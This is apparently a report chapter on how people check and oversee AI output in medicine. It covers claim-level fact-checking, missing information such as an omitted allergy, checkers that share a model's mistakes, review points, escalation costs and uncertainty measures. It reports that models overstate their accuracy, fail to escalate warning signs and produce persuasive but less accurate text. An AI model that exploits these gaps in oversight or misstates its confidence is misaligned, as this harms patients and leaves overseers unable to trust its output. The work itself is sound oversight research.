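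Splitting can also hide errors before any checking starts, because even a correct split can lose the connection between claims. "She is dizzy because of her new blood pressure tablets" becomes "she is dizzy" and "she has new blood pressure tablets". Both claims may be true even if the real cause is blood loss. Splitters seldom misquote the text. A manual check of 410 claims in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found one that misreported the original text and three that the splitter had missed.

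Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *MedSNIP*. They regrouped 5,755 single claims from medical answers into 2,524 units that kept a finding with its interpretation, or a conclusion with its reasons. They then scored models as checkers, on a scale where 1 means flagging every false unit and nothing else. GPT-5.4 scored 0.321 on single claims and 0.431 on the groups. Weaker models gained less, and when software rather than people made the groups, most of them scored lower than they had on single claims.

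They also judged each group twice, once as a general medical statement and once for the specific patient. The two verdicts differed for 4.9% of the groups. A claim like "Ibuprofen is a suitable treatment for knee pain" would get different verdicts because it is reasonable in general but dangerous for the patient on warfarin, and a checker that doesn't have the patient's details will pass it.

### A true discharge summary with a missing allergy

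Suppose a woman goes into hospital with pneumonia. The doctors give her amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and within an hour her face swells. They switch her to an unrelated antibiotic, she recovers, and she goes home. The AI system drafts this summary:

"Admitted with pneumonia. Amoxicillin started on the day of admission. Temperature normal by day three. Discharged on day five, feeling well."

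Every sentence in the summary is true, so it gets a perfect FActScore, and a conformal filter has no false claim to remove. But next winter her own doctor reads it and prescribes amoxicillin again, which could kill her.

The summary also misleads through what it includes. A reader of the second and third sentences together will assume that amoxicillin cured her and that she tolerated it. No sentence states either of these things, so a checker has no claim to refute.

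Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision (how much of what the text says is supported) but not recall (how much of what it should say is there). Their example is a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen.

Filtering can make omissions worse. Suppose the draft had included "possible penicillin allergy", but only one of the five extra drafts mentioned it. The claim would get a low score and the filter might delete it, yet the remaining text would still count as entirely correct. Doubtful statements are often the ones the next doctor most needs, such as a suspected allergy or an unexplained shadow on a scan. A filter can also make safe advice dangerous by deleting a condition, such as "if the clotting test is normal" from "Restart warfarin on Monday if the clotting test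 is normal".

Chen and colleagues therefore measure whether a filtered answer still contains enough correct information to answer the question. For medical text, a simpler precaution is to flag doubtful claims for a person to review and never delete them automatically.

### Why it is harder to show that nothing is missing

A checker can confirm a claim with one good piece of evidence, but must know everything that should be in the output to show that nothing is missing.

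*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) centres on this distinction and classifies checking methods by what their verdicts guarantee. For example, if a model answers that the solution of x² = 4 is x = 2, substituting 2 into the equation confirms that 2 is a solution but will never reveal that the model missed x = −2. Solving the equation by rule proves that there are exactly two solutions. Yin argues that this kind of completeness is possible only for properties that people can define formally, and that fact-checking, diagnosis and legal analysis can at best confirm what somebody has already proposed.

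*Grading the Graders* is a conceptual preprint by one author, with small case studies, but the experimental work points to the same conclusion. Min and colleagues left recall out of their measure, and Huang and colleagues explain that nobody can list all the evidence relevant to claims from free text, so nobody can calculate how much a search has missed.

A hospital can partly check summaries for omissions by listing what every summary must cover, such as allergies, changes to medicines and test results still to come. Software can then search the patient's record for each item. *VERGE* (2026), a system that looks for signs of early-onset bowel cancer in clinical notes, does this for seven findings. Before it accepts that a finding is absent, it searches the whole note for words suggesting otherwise. A similar search might catch the missing allergy, provided that somebody recorded the swelling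 and the software connects "face swollen after antibiotic" with an allergy. The check covers only what is on the list. If the patient's most important problem is that she can't afford her tablets, and the list has no entry for that, a summary that omits it will still pass.

### Checkers that share the model's mistakes

Suppose a model makes a serious error in 10% of letters, and a second model checks them. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated and the second misses 10% of the errors, 1% of letters go out with a serious error. If both models misread the same passages in the same way, the second catches none of the errors and the figure stays at 10%. A hospital can't tell which case applies by checking whether the models agree.

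Scoring claims by how often the model repeats them has the same weakness, because a misreading that appears in all five extra drafts gets the highest possible score.

Yin ranks a verdict from another language model no higher than a model's verdict on its own output, since both can go wrong for the same reasons. That is too strict as a practical rule, because the checkers that Huang and colleagues tested did catch some errors, and a second model that catches a quarter of them is worth having. But the hospital can only find out what share the second model catches by comparing that model's verdicts with an independent reference.

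*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) uses a summary written by the treating clinician as the reference for checking AI output. A model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. It may not fill gaps with its own medical knowledge, so a plausible claim that the summary doesn't mention counts as not addressed. A claim that states a possibility as fact counts as contradicted. This check is sound as long as the clinician wrote the summary without help from the AI, because an AI draft that the clinician only approved could contain the errors the check is supposed to reveal.

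Laboratory results, pharmacy records and later outcomes are independent in the same sense, but they cover only some of a letter's claims. A laboratory result can confirm a potassium level, for example, but not whether the patient understood her instructions.

### Where an exact checker exists

The fifty-claim problem disappears when a checker makes no mistakes. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, has a small core program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A proof with 50,000 steps is then as trustworthy as one with fifty, whether a person or a language model wrote it. The core program checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what people meant, so someone still has to read the statement, though usually not the proof. Yin notes that in one Lean-based system for checking a model's reasoning, a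 language model writes the formal statements too.

Neither medical diagnosis nor legal analysis has an equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A medical test may confirm one disease without excluding a second, and the outcome that would show whether the diagnosis was right may come months later or never. In legal analysis, software can confirm that a cited case exists and contains the quoted words, but not that the lawyer found every contrary case or that a court will accept the comparison between the cited case and the current one.

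Fields like these can still combine checks that use few resources with checks that use many. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, describe a system that scores answers with a low-resource checker, accepts those with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and checks the rest against a more resource-intensive source of truth. It also checks a random sample of the high- and low-scoring answers against that source, since otherwise nobody would discover that the checker had started giving wrong answers high scores. They prove limits on how often the system accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, even if the questions change over time.

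Their tests used mathematics, logic and factual questions, which have known answers. In a hospital, the costly source would often be a clinician, and the proof assumes that source is always right. Iqbal and colleagues found a modest benefit from a similar division of labour in medicine. When their checker judged only the 61% of units it was most confident about, its score rose from 0.491 to 0.552. Somebody else would have to judge the other 39%. The missing penicillin allergy would not be in that 39%, because the checker assesses only claims that are in the text.

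## Where in the workflow should a person review the output?

Automatic checks miss some errors, such as the penicillin allergy omitted from the discharge summary. People can look for these errors at six points, from when a clinic sets the AI a task to the days after the output takes effect. The best point is usually the last one before the harm becomes irreversible, provided the reviewer can see enough then to recognise the error.

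| Review point | Errors a person can still prevent | Cost | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Giving the AI cases it should never handle | A few hours for each kind of task | No pressure |
| Approving a plan | A wrong goal, a missing step, the wrong group of patients | Minutes for each plan | The whole job waits |
| Approving a draft before release | Errors that show in the text or in the records beside it | Minutes for each draft | Hours for a routine question, because the patient is waiting |
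| Approving an action before it executes | A wrong drug, dose or patient | Less for each action, but many interruptions | The agent waits, perhaps halfway through a job |
| Watching live with power to stop | Whatever has not yet happened in a conversation that is going wrong | The full length of every conversation | Seconds |
| Checking afterwards | Later repeats of the error, and harm that has not yet followed from it | Minutes for each output read, so a sample is cheap | Before the patient acts, if the check is to help that patient |

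A person is in the loop only if they approve each draft or action. Someone who watches the AI live or checks its output afterwards is on the loop. If staff set the task and approve a plan but see nothing after that, the AI is operating autonomously.

### Before the AI starts

Setting the task includes deciding which cases the AI may handle. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses, at a primary care clinic in Boston. The study excluded pregnant patients, patients with mental health complaints, and anyone clinic staff thought needed emergency care.

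Rules like these take little effort because one decision covers every later case, but the clinic can apply them only to what it knows before the case begins. In Boston, two patients with excluded problems, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health, still reached the chat because the complaint in their records was not the one they wanted to discuss. This became clear only during the chat.

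Approving a plan comes a step later. Suppose the clinic asks an agent to remind patients on warfarin about overdue clotting tests. The agent plans to find everyone on warfarin whose last test was more than twelve weeks ago and write to them. A nurse who reads the plan may notice that patients who started warfarin last month need tests much more often. She can then fix the whole batch of letters by correcting one line. But she can't tell from the plan that the agent will later misread one patient's test date. The agent may also change its plan if something unexpected happens, and her approval doesn't cover the new plan unless the software makes the agent ask again.

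### Approving a draft before release

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested draft approval with g-AMIE. This version of AMIE is not allowed to give patients individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation fitted to their situation. The work has four stages.

1. One agent takes the patient's history by text chat. It asks general questions, then questions that help to decide between possible diagnoses, and finally gives the patient a summary to correct.
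2. A second agent screens every message for individual advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the message up to three times if it finds any.
3. A third agent writes a structured note, with separate sections for what the patient reported, what anyone measured, the likely diagnoses and the plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps.
4. A physician sees the note, the draft and the full transcript on one screen, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

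The patient has left the chat by the last stage, so the physician can do it whenever there is time.

Vedadi and colleagues tried this on 60 simulated scenarios. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Both groups of clinicians worked under the same ban on advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note and draft. More experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing which came from the AI, and another group of physicians rated the results.

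| | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations free of individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Drafts accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| High rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Cases where edits left the diagnosis no better | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. The consultation time came from an earlier study, and physicians seldom consult by text, so the saving compared with an ordinary appointment is unknown. The comparison between the AI and the clinicians is also weak evidence about the clinicians' usual work, since neither group normally takes a history without giving advice.

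The results of the review itself are less encouraging. Editing improved 4 of the 60 g-AMIE diagnoses, made 13 (21.7%) worse and left 43 unchanged, so 93.3% did not improve. The raters also judged that the physicians had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that the accepted drafts were right.

Vedadi and colleagues give several possible reasons. They had not trained the reviewing physicians for the task, and the raters may have had a different setting in mind. The pattern could partly be regression towards the mean, since a very good diagnosis has more room to get worse than to improve. Many edits, such as removing invented details or telling the patient when to seek urgent care, also would not show up in a rating of the diagnosis. On this evidence, the reviewers may have made the messages safer, but they did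 not make the diagnoses more accurate.

A person who reviews drafts is also limited by what the interview missed. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms on the examiners' lists, more than either group of clinicians did, and nobody would expect a good clinician to cover them all. But a physician who notices a missing question hours later can't simply ask it. The only remedy in this design was a follow-up consultation, and physicians told the researchers they wanted easier ways to contact the patient.

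### Approving an action before it executes

An action is often easier to review than a letter because it contains less to check. K Health, an American online clinic that Vedadi and colleagues describe, uses a chatbot to interview patients and propose treatments, but a physician reviews each prescription before the clinic issues it. The physician can check one drug and one dose against the patient's record.

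A reviewer who checks actions one at a time can miss an error that developed over several steps. Suppose an agent tidies the warfarin patient's record and removes warfarin from her medicine list because the last prescription has run out. Later it asks a nurse to approve ibuprofen. The nurse checks the list, finds no warfarin and approves. To catch the error, the nurse would have to see the agent's earlier changes, or the clinic would have to require approval for changes to the list too.

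An agent may take dozens of steps in one job, most of them harmless. If a nurse has to approve every record the agent opens, she will soon stop reading the requests. The clinic can let the agent look things up freely and require her approval only for actions that would be hard to undo, such as sending a message or changing a dose.

### Watching live

In the Boston study, AMIE told real patients about possible diagnoses, so Brodeur and colleagues had a physician watch every chat. One hundred patients completed a chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The physician followed the patient's shared screen over a video call, out of sight, and had instructions to stop the chat on any of four grounds:

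- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or somebody else
- significant distress caused by the interaction
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

The physicians stopped none of the chats but stepped in with remarks in three. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The physicians also spoke to every patient right after the chat and had instructions to correct any mistakes they had noticed. Counting only stopped chats therefore understates how much the supervisors contributed.

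It is also hard to know how AMIE would do without a physician watching. Patients knew that one was, which may have changed how they behaved. None of the patients needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would send such a patient to hospital. And a hundred chats are too few to rule out rare severe errors.

Live supervision occupies a physician for the whole chat, in addition to the appointment that follows. In Boston it also required patients to have a laptop or desktop computer, and about 7% of those who enrolled could not finish because of device problems. Brodeur and colleagues call live supervision resource-intensive but suggest that it can serve as a gold standard for safety. That seems right for a first trial with real patients, but making it permanent would remove most of the reason for using the AI.

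Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, sends its replies to patients before a doctor reviews them. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes, and can edit it or take over the conversation. This lets the doctor do other things between replies, but a patient may act on a bad reply before the doctor reads it.

The Boston study had another review point between the chat and the appointment, when each patient's own clinician was supposed to read the transcript. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), clinicians said they'd had no chance to read it. Research staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records.

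### Checking afterwards

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot for people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The trial gave 106 adults access to Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. Staff checked every reply after Therabot had sent it and contacted the participant if the reply was inappropriate, according to the National Elf Service's summary of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

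Staff stepped in 28 times, 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from Therabot, such as medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in total. If Therabot answered each one, staff read roughly 2,000 replies for every one they corrected. Nobody knows how many bad replies staff missed, or what participants did before the corrections arrived.

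Four weeks into the trial, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points among people with access to Therabot and by 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. Staff were checking the chatbot's output, so the result cannot show how it would perform alone. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, found that most studies reported no human monitoring. It describes Therabot as having the most rigorous "human-in-the-loop" approach, although Therabot's staff were on the loop.

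The sooner a person reviews the output, the more harm the review can prevent. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (2025), staff checked the conversations for alarming chatbot comments two or three times a week, so a dangerous suggestion could go unnoticed for days. That delay may be acceptable for advice about quitting smoking, but a patient given bad advice about warfarin could be bleeding by then.

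Sampling takes even less time. If the clinic receives 200 messages a day and a nurse needs two minutes to review each reply, reviewing them all takes nearly seven hours, while reviewing a random 5% takes 20 minutes. The sample lets the clinic estimate how often the assistant makes mistakes and whether it is getting worse. It gives individual patients almost no protection, because a dangerous reply has a 95% chance of not being reviewed.

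### When a review is worth its cost

Whether a review pays depends on how often the reviewer fixes errors, how often they spoil good work, and what each outcome costs. The expected gain for each output reviewed is

p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M − c

where

- p is the share of outputs that contain an error
- d is the chance that the reviewer finds and fixes an error
- L is the cost of an error that takes effect
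- f is the chance that the reviewer spoils a good output
- M is the cost of a spoiled output
- c is the cost of the review, including any delay

Suppose 2% of the clinic's replies contain an error, each error costs $10,000, the nurse spoils 1% of good replies at a cost of $1,000 each, and each review costs $15. If she fixes 60% of errors, the clinic saves an average of $120 per reply in avoided errors and loses $9.80 to spoiled replies and $15 to the review, for a net gain of about $95. If she fixes only 10%, the savings fall to $20 and the clinic loses about $5 for each reply she reviews. The review breaks even when she fixes about 12% of errors.

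We can use the same formula to compare review points. If the nurse reads replies an hour after they go out, she may still recognise 60% of the errors, but perhaps half the patients will have taken the tablet by then. Her chance of fixing an error in time is then 30%, and the gain falls from $95 to about $35.

Review can also make output worse, and the g-AMIE trial suggests that this loss can be large. Physicians' edits improved 4 diagnoses and made 13 worse. For diagnosis alone, review would have been worthwhile only if the average improvement mattered more than three times as much as the average deterioration, even before counting the physicians' time. That is possible, since one correction that saves a life outweighs many small losses of precision, but the trial did not measure harm to patients.

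The chance of fixing an error, d, depends on the reviewer's workload. A nurse with 200 replies to read will probably catch a smaller share of the errors than one with 20, so reviewing more cases can lower d for all of them. Errors also differ in severity, and a reviewer who corrects spelling but misses drug interactions has a high d for errors with a low L. The clinic should therefore do the calculation separately for severe errors. People who object to putting a price on a death can still use the formula to compare two ways of using the same nurse's time.

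### Escalating only some cases

The clinic can use selective escalation, in which the system handles the cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest to a person. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India that Vedadi and colleagues describe, sends questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer.

Suppose the clinic had a signal that flagged a fifth of the replies, and these contained 60% of the errors. The error rate among flagged replies would be 6%. With the nurse who fixes only 10% of errors, reviewing just the flagged replies gains about $7 for each reply the assistant writes, while reviewing everything loses $5. With the nurse who fixes 60%, reviewing the flagged replies gains $67, but reviewing everything gains $95. Selective escalation is therefore most useful when review is expensive or not very effective, and a clinic with good, cheap reviewers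 may do better to review everything.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when a system should escalate if the person always gives the right answer. The system should act only if its chance of being correct is at least

1 − (cost of review / cost of an error)

This is the formula above with d set to 1 and f to 0. With the clinic's figures, the threshold is 1 − 15/10,000, or 99.85%. The threshold is lower when the reviewer is fallible. For the nurse who fixes 60% of errors and spoils 1% of good replies, review is worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeds about 0.4%, so the assistant should act alone only when it is at least 99.6% likely to be right.

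Language models do not apply such a rule reliably. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions such as whether somebody would cancel a hotel booking or whether a lender would approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the accuracy was 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was 91%. Two models tended to escalate more than half the time even as the accuracy approached 100%. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold for escalating, so an organisation that changes models may unintentionally change how many cases reach its staff.

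Instructions help some models. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as escalating and let it reason for longer, its share of correct escalation decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Training a small Qwen model to calculate the expected cost brought its share to nearly 100%, but the researchers were still supplying the probability of being right. Without it, the trained model made up probabilities, and its score fell to about 84%. Models can learn the rule fairly easily, but it is harder to find a trustworthy probability to put into it. By the researchers' estimate, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

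### Measuring a model's uncertainty

A simple measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to each token as it writes, but this can be badly misleading. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with almost complete certainty, when the correct answer was B. When the researchers asked the same question five times, the model answered D, A, B, D and C. Each token had a high probability given the text the model had already written, even though the answer varied between attempts.

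Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this observation into a method for free text. It works in three steps. The software asks the model the same question about ten times. It then groups answers that mean the same thing, using a language model to test whether each answer implies the other. "You should not take ibuprofen" and "please avoid ibuprofen" go into one group although the words differ. Finally, it calculates how spread out the answers are:

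semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If eight advise against ibuprofen and two allow it, it is 0.72, and if they divide five to five, it is 1. The clinic would escalate any question whose entropy exceeded a limit.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With entropy over the exact wording, the figure was 69%. The method therefore helps reviewers decide which cases to look at first, although many wrong answers still look as certain as right ones. Long texts take more work because the software has to split them into claims, write a question that each claim would answer, and ask the model each question several times.

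Later methods try to measure uncertainty with less computation or greater sensitivity. Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, group answers by turning each sentence into a list of numbers and measuring the distances between the lists, which avoids comparing every pair with a language model. They restrict the method to short factual answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains a model to give more varied answers so that its uncertainty shows. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) has an agent estimate, while it is still writing, whether its final answer will be correct, so that it can hand over early. The gains depend on how well these estimates match actual outcomes.

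Where confidence does predict errors, escalation can work very well. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent made 69% of its decisions alone at one threshold, and 250 of those 251 decisions were valid. That error rate of 0.4% is about where review breaks even in the clinic example with the better nurse. Raising the threshold reduced the share of decisions the agent made alone to 44%.

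### Errors that a confident model never escalates

Semantic entropy, like scoring claims by how often a model repeats them, misses errors that the model makes consistently. If a patient's record doesn't list her warfarin and all ten drafts tell her that ibuprofen is fine, the entropy is 0, so no nurse sees the message.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method, semantic entropy, detects answers that are wrong and arbitrary but does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested this on questions that people often get wrong. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with a score of only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, while programs that read the model's internal activity scored between 0.77 and 0.92. But a clinic that rents a closed model can't use such programs.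 Farquhar and colleagues also found that a related method, which learns from labelled examples, got worse when the questions differed from those examples.

Medical evidence supports the same conclusion. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed or blurred clinical information in medical questions. The models became less accurate, but their confidence did not fall to match, so they made more confident errors. In the Boston study, neither AMIE's confidence nor its entropy was related to whether its diagnosis was right, and its confidence rose as the chats went on. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that on hard questions about medical images, the stated confidence of two small models was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

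For *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 short episodes of clinic work in which a model had to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. Some were straightforward. In others, a fact was missing, two sources disagreed, or a warning symptom appeared late. Five small open models missed between 32% and 97% of the cases they should have escalated, even when instructed to look for such problems. The best model chose correctly in 97% of the straightforward episodes but missed 32% of the escalations, mostly by asking the patient another question. The models' written reasons often included the warning sign that should have made them escalate.

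A rule based only on the models' stated confidence brought no improvement. Zheng and colleagues did better with a program that searched the text for signs of trouble, such as contradictions or warning symptoms, which reduced missed escalations to between 12% and 24%. But the program relied on particular phrases, and when these were reworded it recognised none of them. It would probably also miss a patient who writes that her gums "have been odd lately". The study used small models and invented cases, with one author's judgement as the standard, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems. The phrase list, however, would fail on reworded text whichever model it was checking.

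Escalating to a stronger model before involving a person can't correct errors that both models make. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a model that judges other models' answers. On one benchmark, GPT-6 also made 15 of that model's 75 errors.

Clinics can avoid part of the problem by using triggers that don't depend on the model's confidence. Ordinary software could check the pharmacy's record and send every painkiller question from a patient on warfarin to a nurse, however the patient words it. The nurse would see many replies that were already correct. For patients who get warfarin elsewhere, the clinic would still depend on the assistant to ask what else they take.

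## Can a person check the output without redoing the work?

Passing a reply to a nurse helps only if she can tell whether it is right. Relins and Birks argue that, for much open-ended output, a reviewer can tell only by repeating the work the AI was supposed to save. Where that is true, an organisation has to choose between meaningful review and saving time. It seems to be true of some tasks, including some very serious ones, but others take much less time to check than to do.

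### The dilemma

Relins and Birks develop the argument using policing as an example. A face-matching program gives a score with a known error rate, and the officer decides whether the match makes sense given other facts, such as that the suspect was in custody on the night of the crime. The officer doesn't have to check how the program compared the faces.

Suppose a language model does an analyst's job by reading forty police reports about one address and writing a two-page assessment of the risk to a child who lives there. To find an error, a reviewer must either already know the right analysis, which makes the AI's version unnecessary, or work it out independently, which repeats the work. Otherwise, the reviewer has to approve the assessment on trust. Relins and Birks therefore call it incoherent to promise both the productivity of automated analysis and the safety of human judgement over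 it. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until better evidence exists.

The argument depends on four premises:

1. A reviewer can find errors only by knowing or deriving the right analysis.
2. Deriving it takes about as long as doing the work without AI.
3. A check that stops short of this is worthless.
4. The AI's version is no use to somebody who has derived their own.

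The first premise holds for omissions, since a reviewer can't tell from the assessment what it leaves out, just as no one could tell from the discharge summary that an allergy was missing. But a reviewer can find other errors without a complete analysis. If the child is four on the first page and seven on the second, one of the ages is wrong. If the assessment quotes a report, the reviewer can check the quotation against it. The reviewer may also know something that isn't in the reports, for example that the father moved back in yesterday.

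The second premise is false for some problems. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 can take 24 trial divisions, but one multiplication confirms that they are 89 and 97. Most office work has no such shortcut. It consists of reading the material, deciding what it means and writing the result, and a draft spares a careful reviewer only the writing. If W is the time the work takes without AI, C the time needed to check a draft, and r the share of drafts that the reviewer has to redo from scratch, review saves time only when

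C < (1 − r) × W

If an analyst needs five hours to write an assessment and has to redo one AI draft in five, checking each draft must take less than four hours to save time. Relins and Birks in effect claim that meaningful checking takes about as long as writing the assessment.

The third premise is too strong. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors are relatively easy to find, since somebody who was at the appointment knows what people said. Relins and Birks have a better objection to partial checks, which is that fluency makes people trust prose. They cite experiments with nearly 77,000 participants in which the techniques that made language models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A supervisor who confirms three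 quotations may trust the rest of the assessment more than they should.

The fourth premise leaves out the value of a second opinion. An analyst who writes an assessment before reading the AI's can look into every difference between them. This takes longer than working without AI, but it may be worthwhile when a child's safety is at stake.

The idea of checking the output without redoing the work is coherent, but it involves a trade-off between saving time and finding errors. How bad the trade-off is depends on the task.

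### How long clinicians take with AI drafts

Replies to patients' messages are the best-studied case, and AI drafts have saved little or no time. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to receive AI drafts either immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who had none. Across 10,679 replies, the drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and made replies 17.9% longer. Time spent replying fell by 5.9%, but this could easily be due to chance.

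In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) timed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. Clinicians who started with a blank page typically spent 34 seconds reading and 88 seconds writing. Those who used a substantial part of an AI draft typically spent 53 seconds reading and 74 writing, which is 19 seconds more reading and 14 seconds less writing. Total times were 153 seconds with a draft and 157 without, which is no significant difference. Clinicians who started with a draft and then discarded nearly all of it took 171 seconds. The clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the drafts they kept were probably the better ones.

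Other studies give similar results. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* found no significant change in the time clinicians spent reading or writing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that drafts cut turnaround time by 6.76% at a New York health system, but staff used only 19.4% of them. The AI also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading a message and its draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and calls the measured time savings inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that drafts reduced their burden.

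Many of these studies used older models, and better drafts would need less editing. But most of the work in a fifty-word reply is reading the patient's message and record and deciding what she needs, and a better model doesn't shorten the time that takes.

A reviewer also has to think of the answer to notice what a draft leaves out. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto et al., 2026) compared drafts with replies written by expert clinicians. Drafts from three small models given minimal instructions contained, on average, only 26% of what the experts had written. That figure probably exaggerates the editing needed, since two good clinicians would also write different replies. But the models were especially poor at asking patients for more information. A draft to the warfarin patient might correctly advise against ibuprofen without asking whether she has already taken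 any, and the nurse will notice the missing question only if she considers what she would have asked.

With clinical notes, by contrast, checking and editing an AI draft seems to take less time than writing the note. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combined 17 studies that counted time spent reviewing and editing. Sixteen found a notable decrease in documentation time, and the other measured replies to patients' messages. The results varied widely, and their pattern suggests that some small studies with disappointing results were never published. Still, the difference between notes and messages makes sense, because a doctor who has just seen the patient already knows what the note should say, and writing it is a large part of the work. In a small orthopaedic study, *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, physicians took 55 seconds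 to edit an AI note and 81 seconds to write one themselves.

Summaries of old records are harder to check, because the clinician may never have read the originals. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* reports that time spent reviewing records fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds after clinicians started receiving AI summaries. A clinician who opened every note to verify the summary would probably have saved no time.

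| Task | What the reviewer can check against | Does checking take much less time than doing the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation with a link to its source | The source | Yes, although the quotation may be unrepresentative |
| Note of an appointment the reviewer attended | Their own memory | Usually |
| Program with thorough tests | The test results | Yes for what the tests cover, but not for whether the program is the right one |
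| Reply to a patient's message | The record and the reviewer's own judgement | Seldom |
| Summary of records the reviewer hasn't read | All the records | No, if the check has to find omissions |
| Assessment of risk from many reports | All the reports, and a judgement of how much each matters | No |

Tests are an incomplete check, even for programs. Relins and Birks cite work showing that AI-written code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use.

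### Generating costs less than checking

Reviewing AI output saves time only if checking it is faster than having a person do the work. Even then, reviewers will fall behind if the AI produces work faster than they can check it, since low generation costs let an organisation produce far more than its staff can read.

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of generating misinformation with the cost of checking it. They had seven models write false or misleading articles on 60 topics, using seven prompting methods. An AI agent with web search then checked the articles. An average article cost 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check, a ratio of 12.4. The ratio was 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most expensive model, but 147 for Qwen3.5-Flash and 169 for Grok-4.1-Fast.

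Checking an article cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written it, while generating one cost between 0.13 and 4.34 cents. The ratio of checking cost to generation cost therefore rises whenever generation gets cheaper, even if the cost of checking stays the same. So the high ratios don't mean that articles from the cheap models were 169 times harder to check than to write.

The material was also unusually hard to check, because the models had instructions to mislead and many articles combined real institutions with invented experts. A clinic's draft should be easier to check, particularly if it links to the patient's record. However, no person did any of the checking. At the $15 per review assumed for the clinic earlier, a human check would cost about a thousand times as much as generating one of these articles.

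### Code review as the bottleneck

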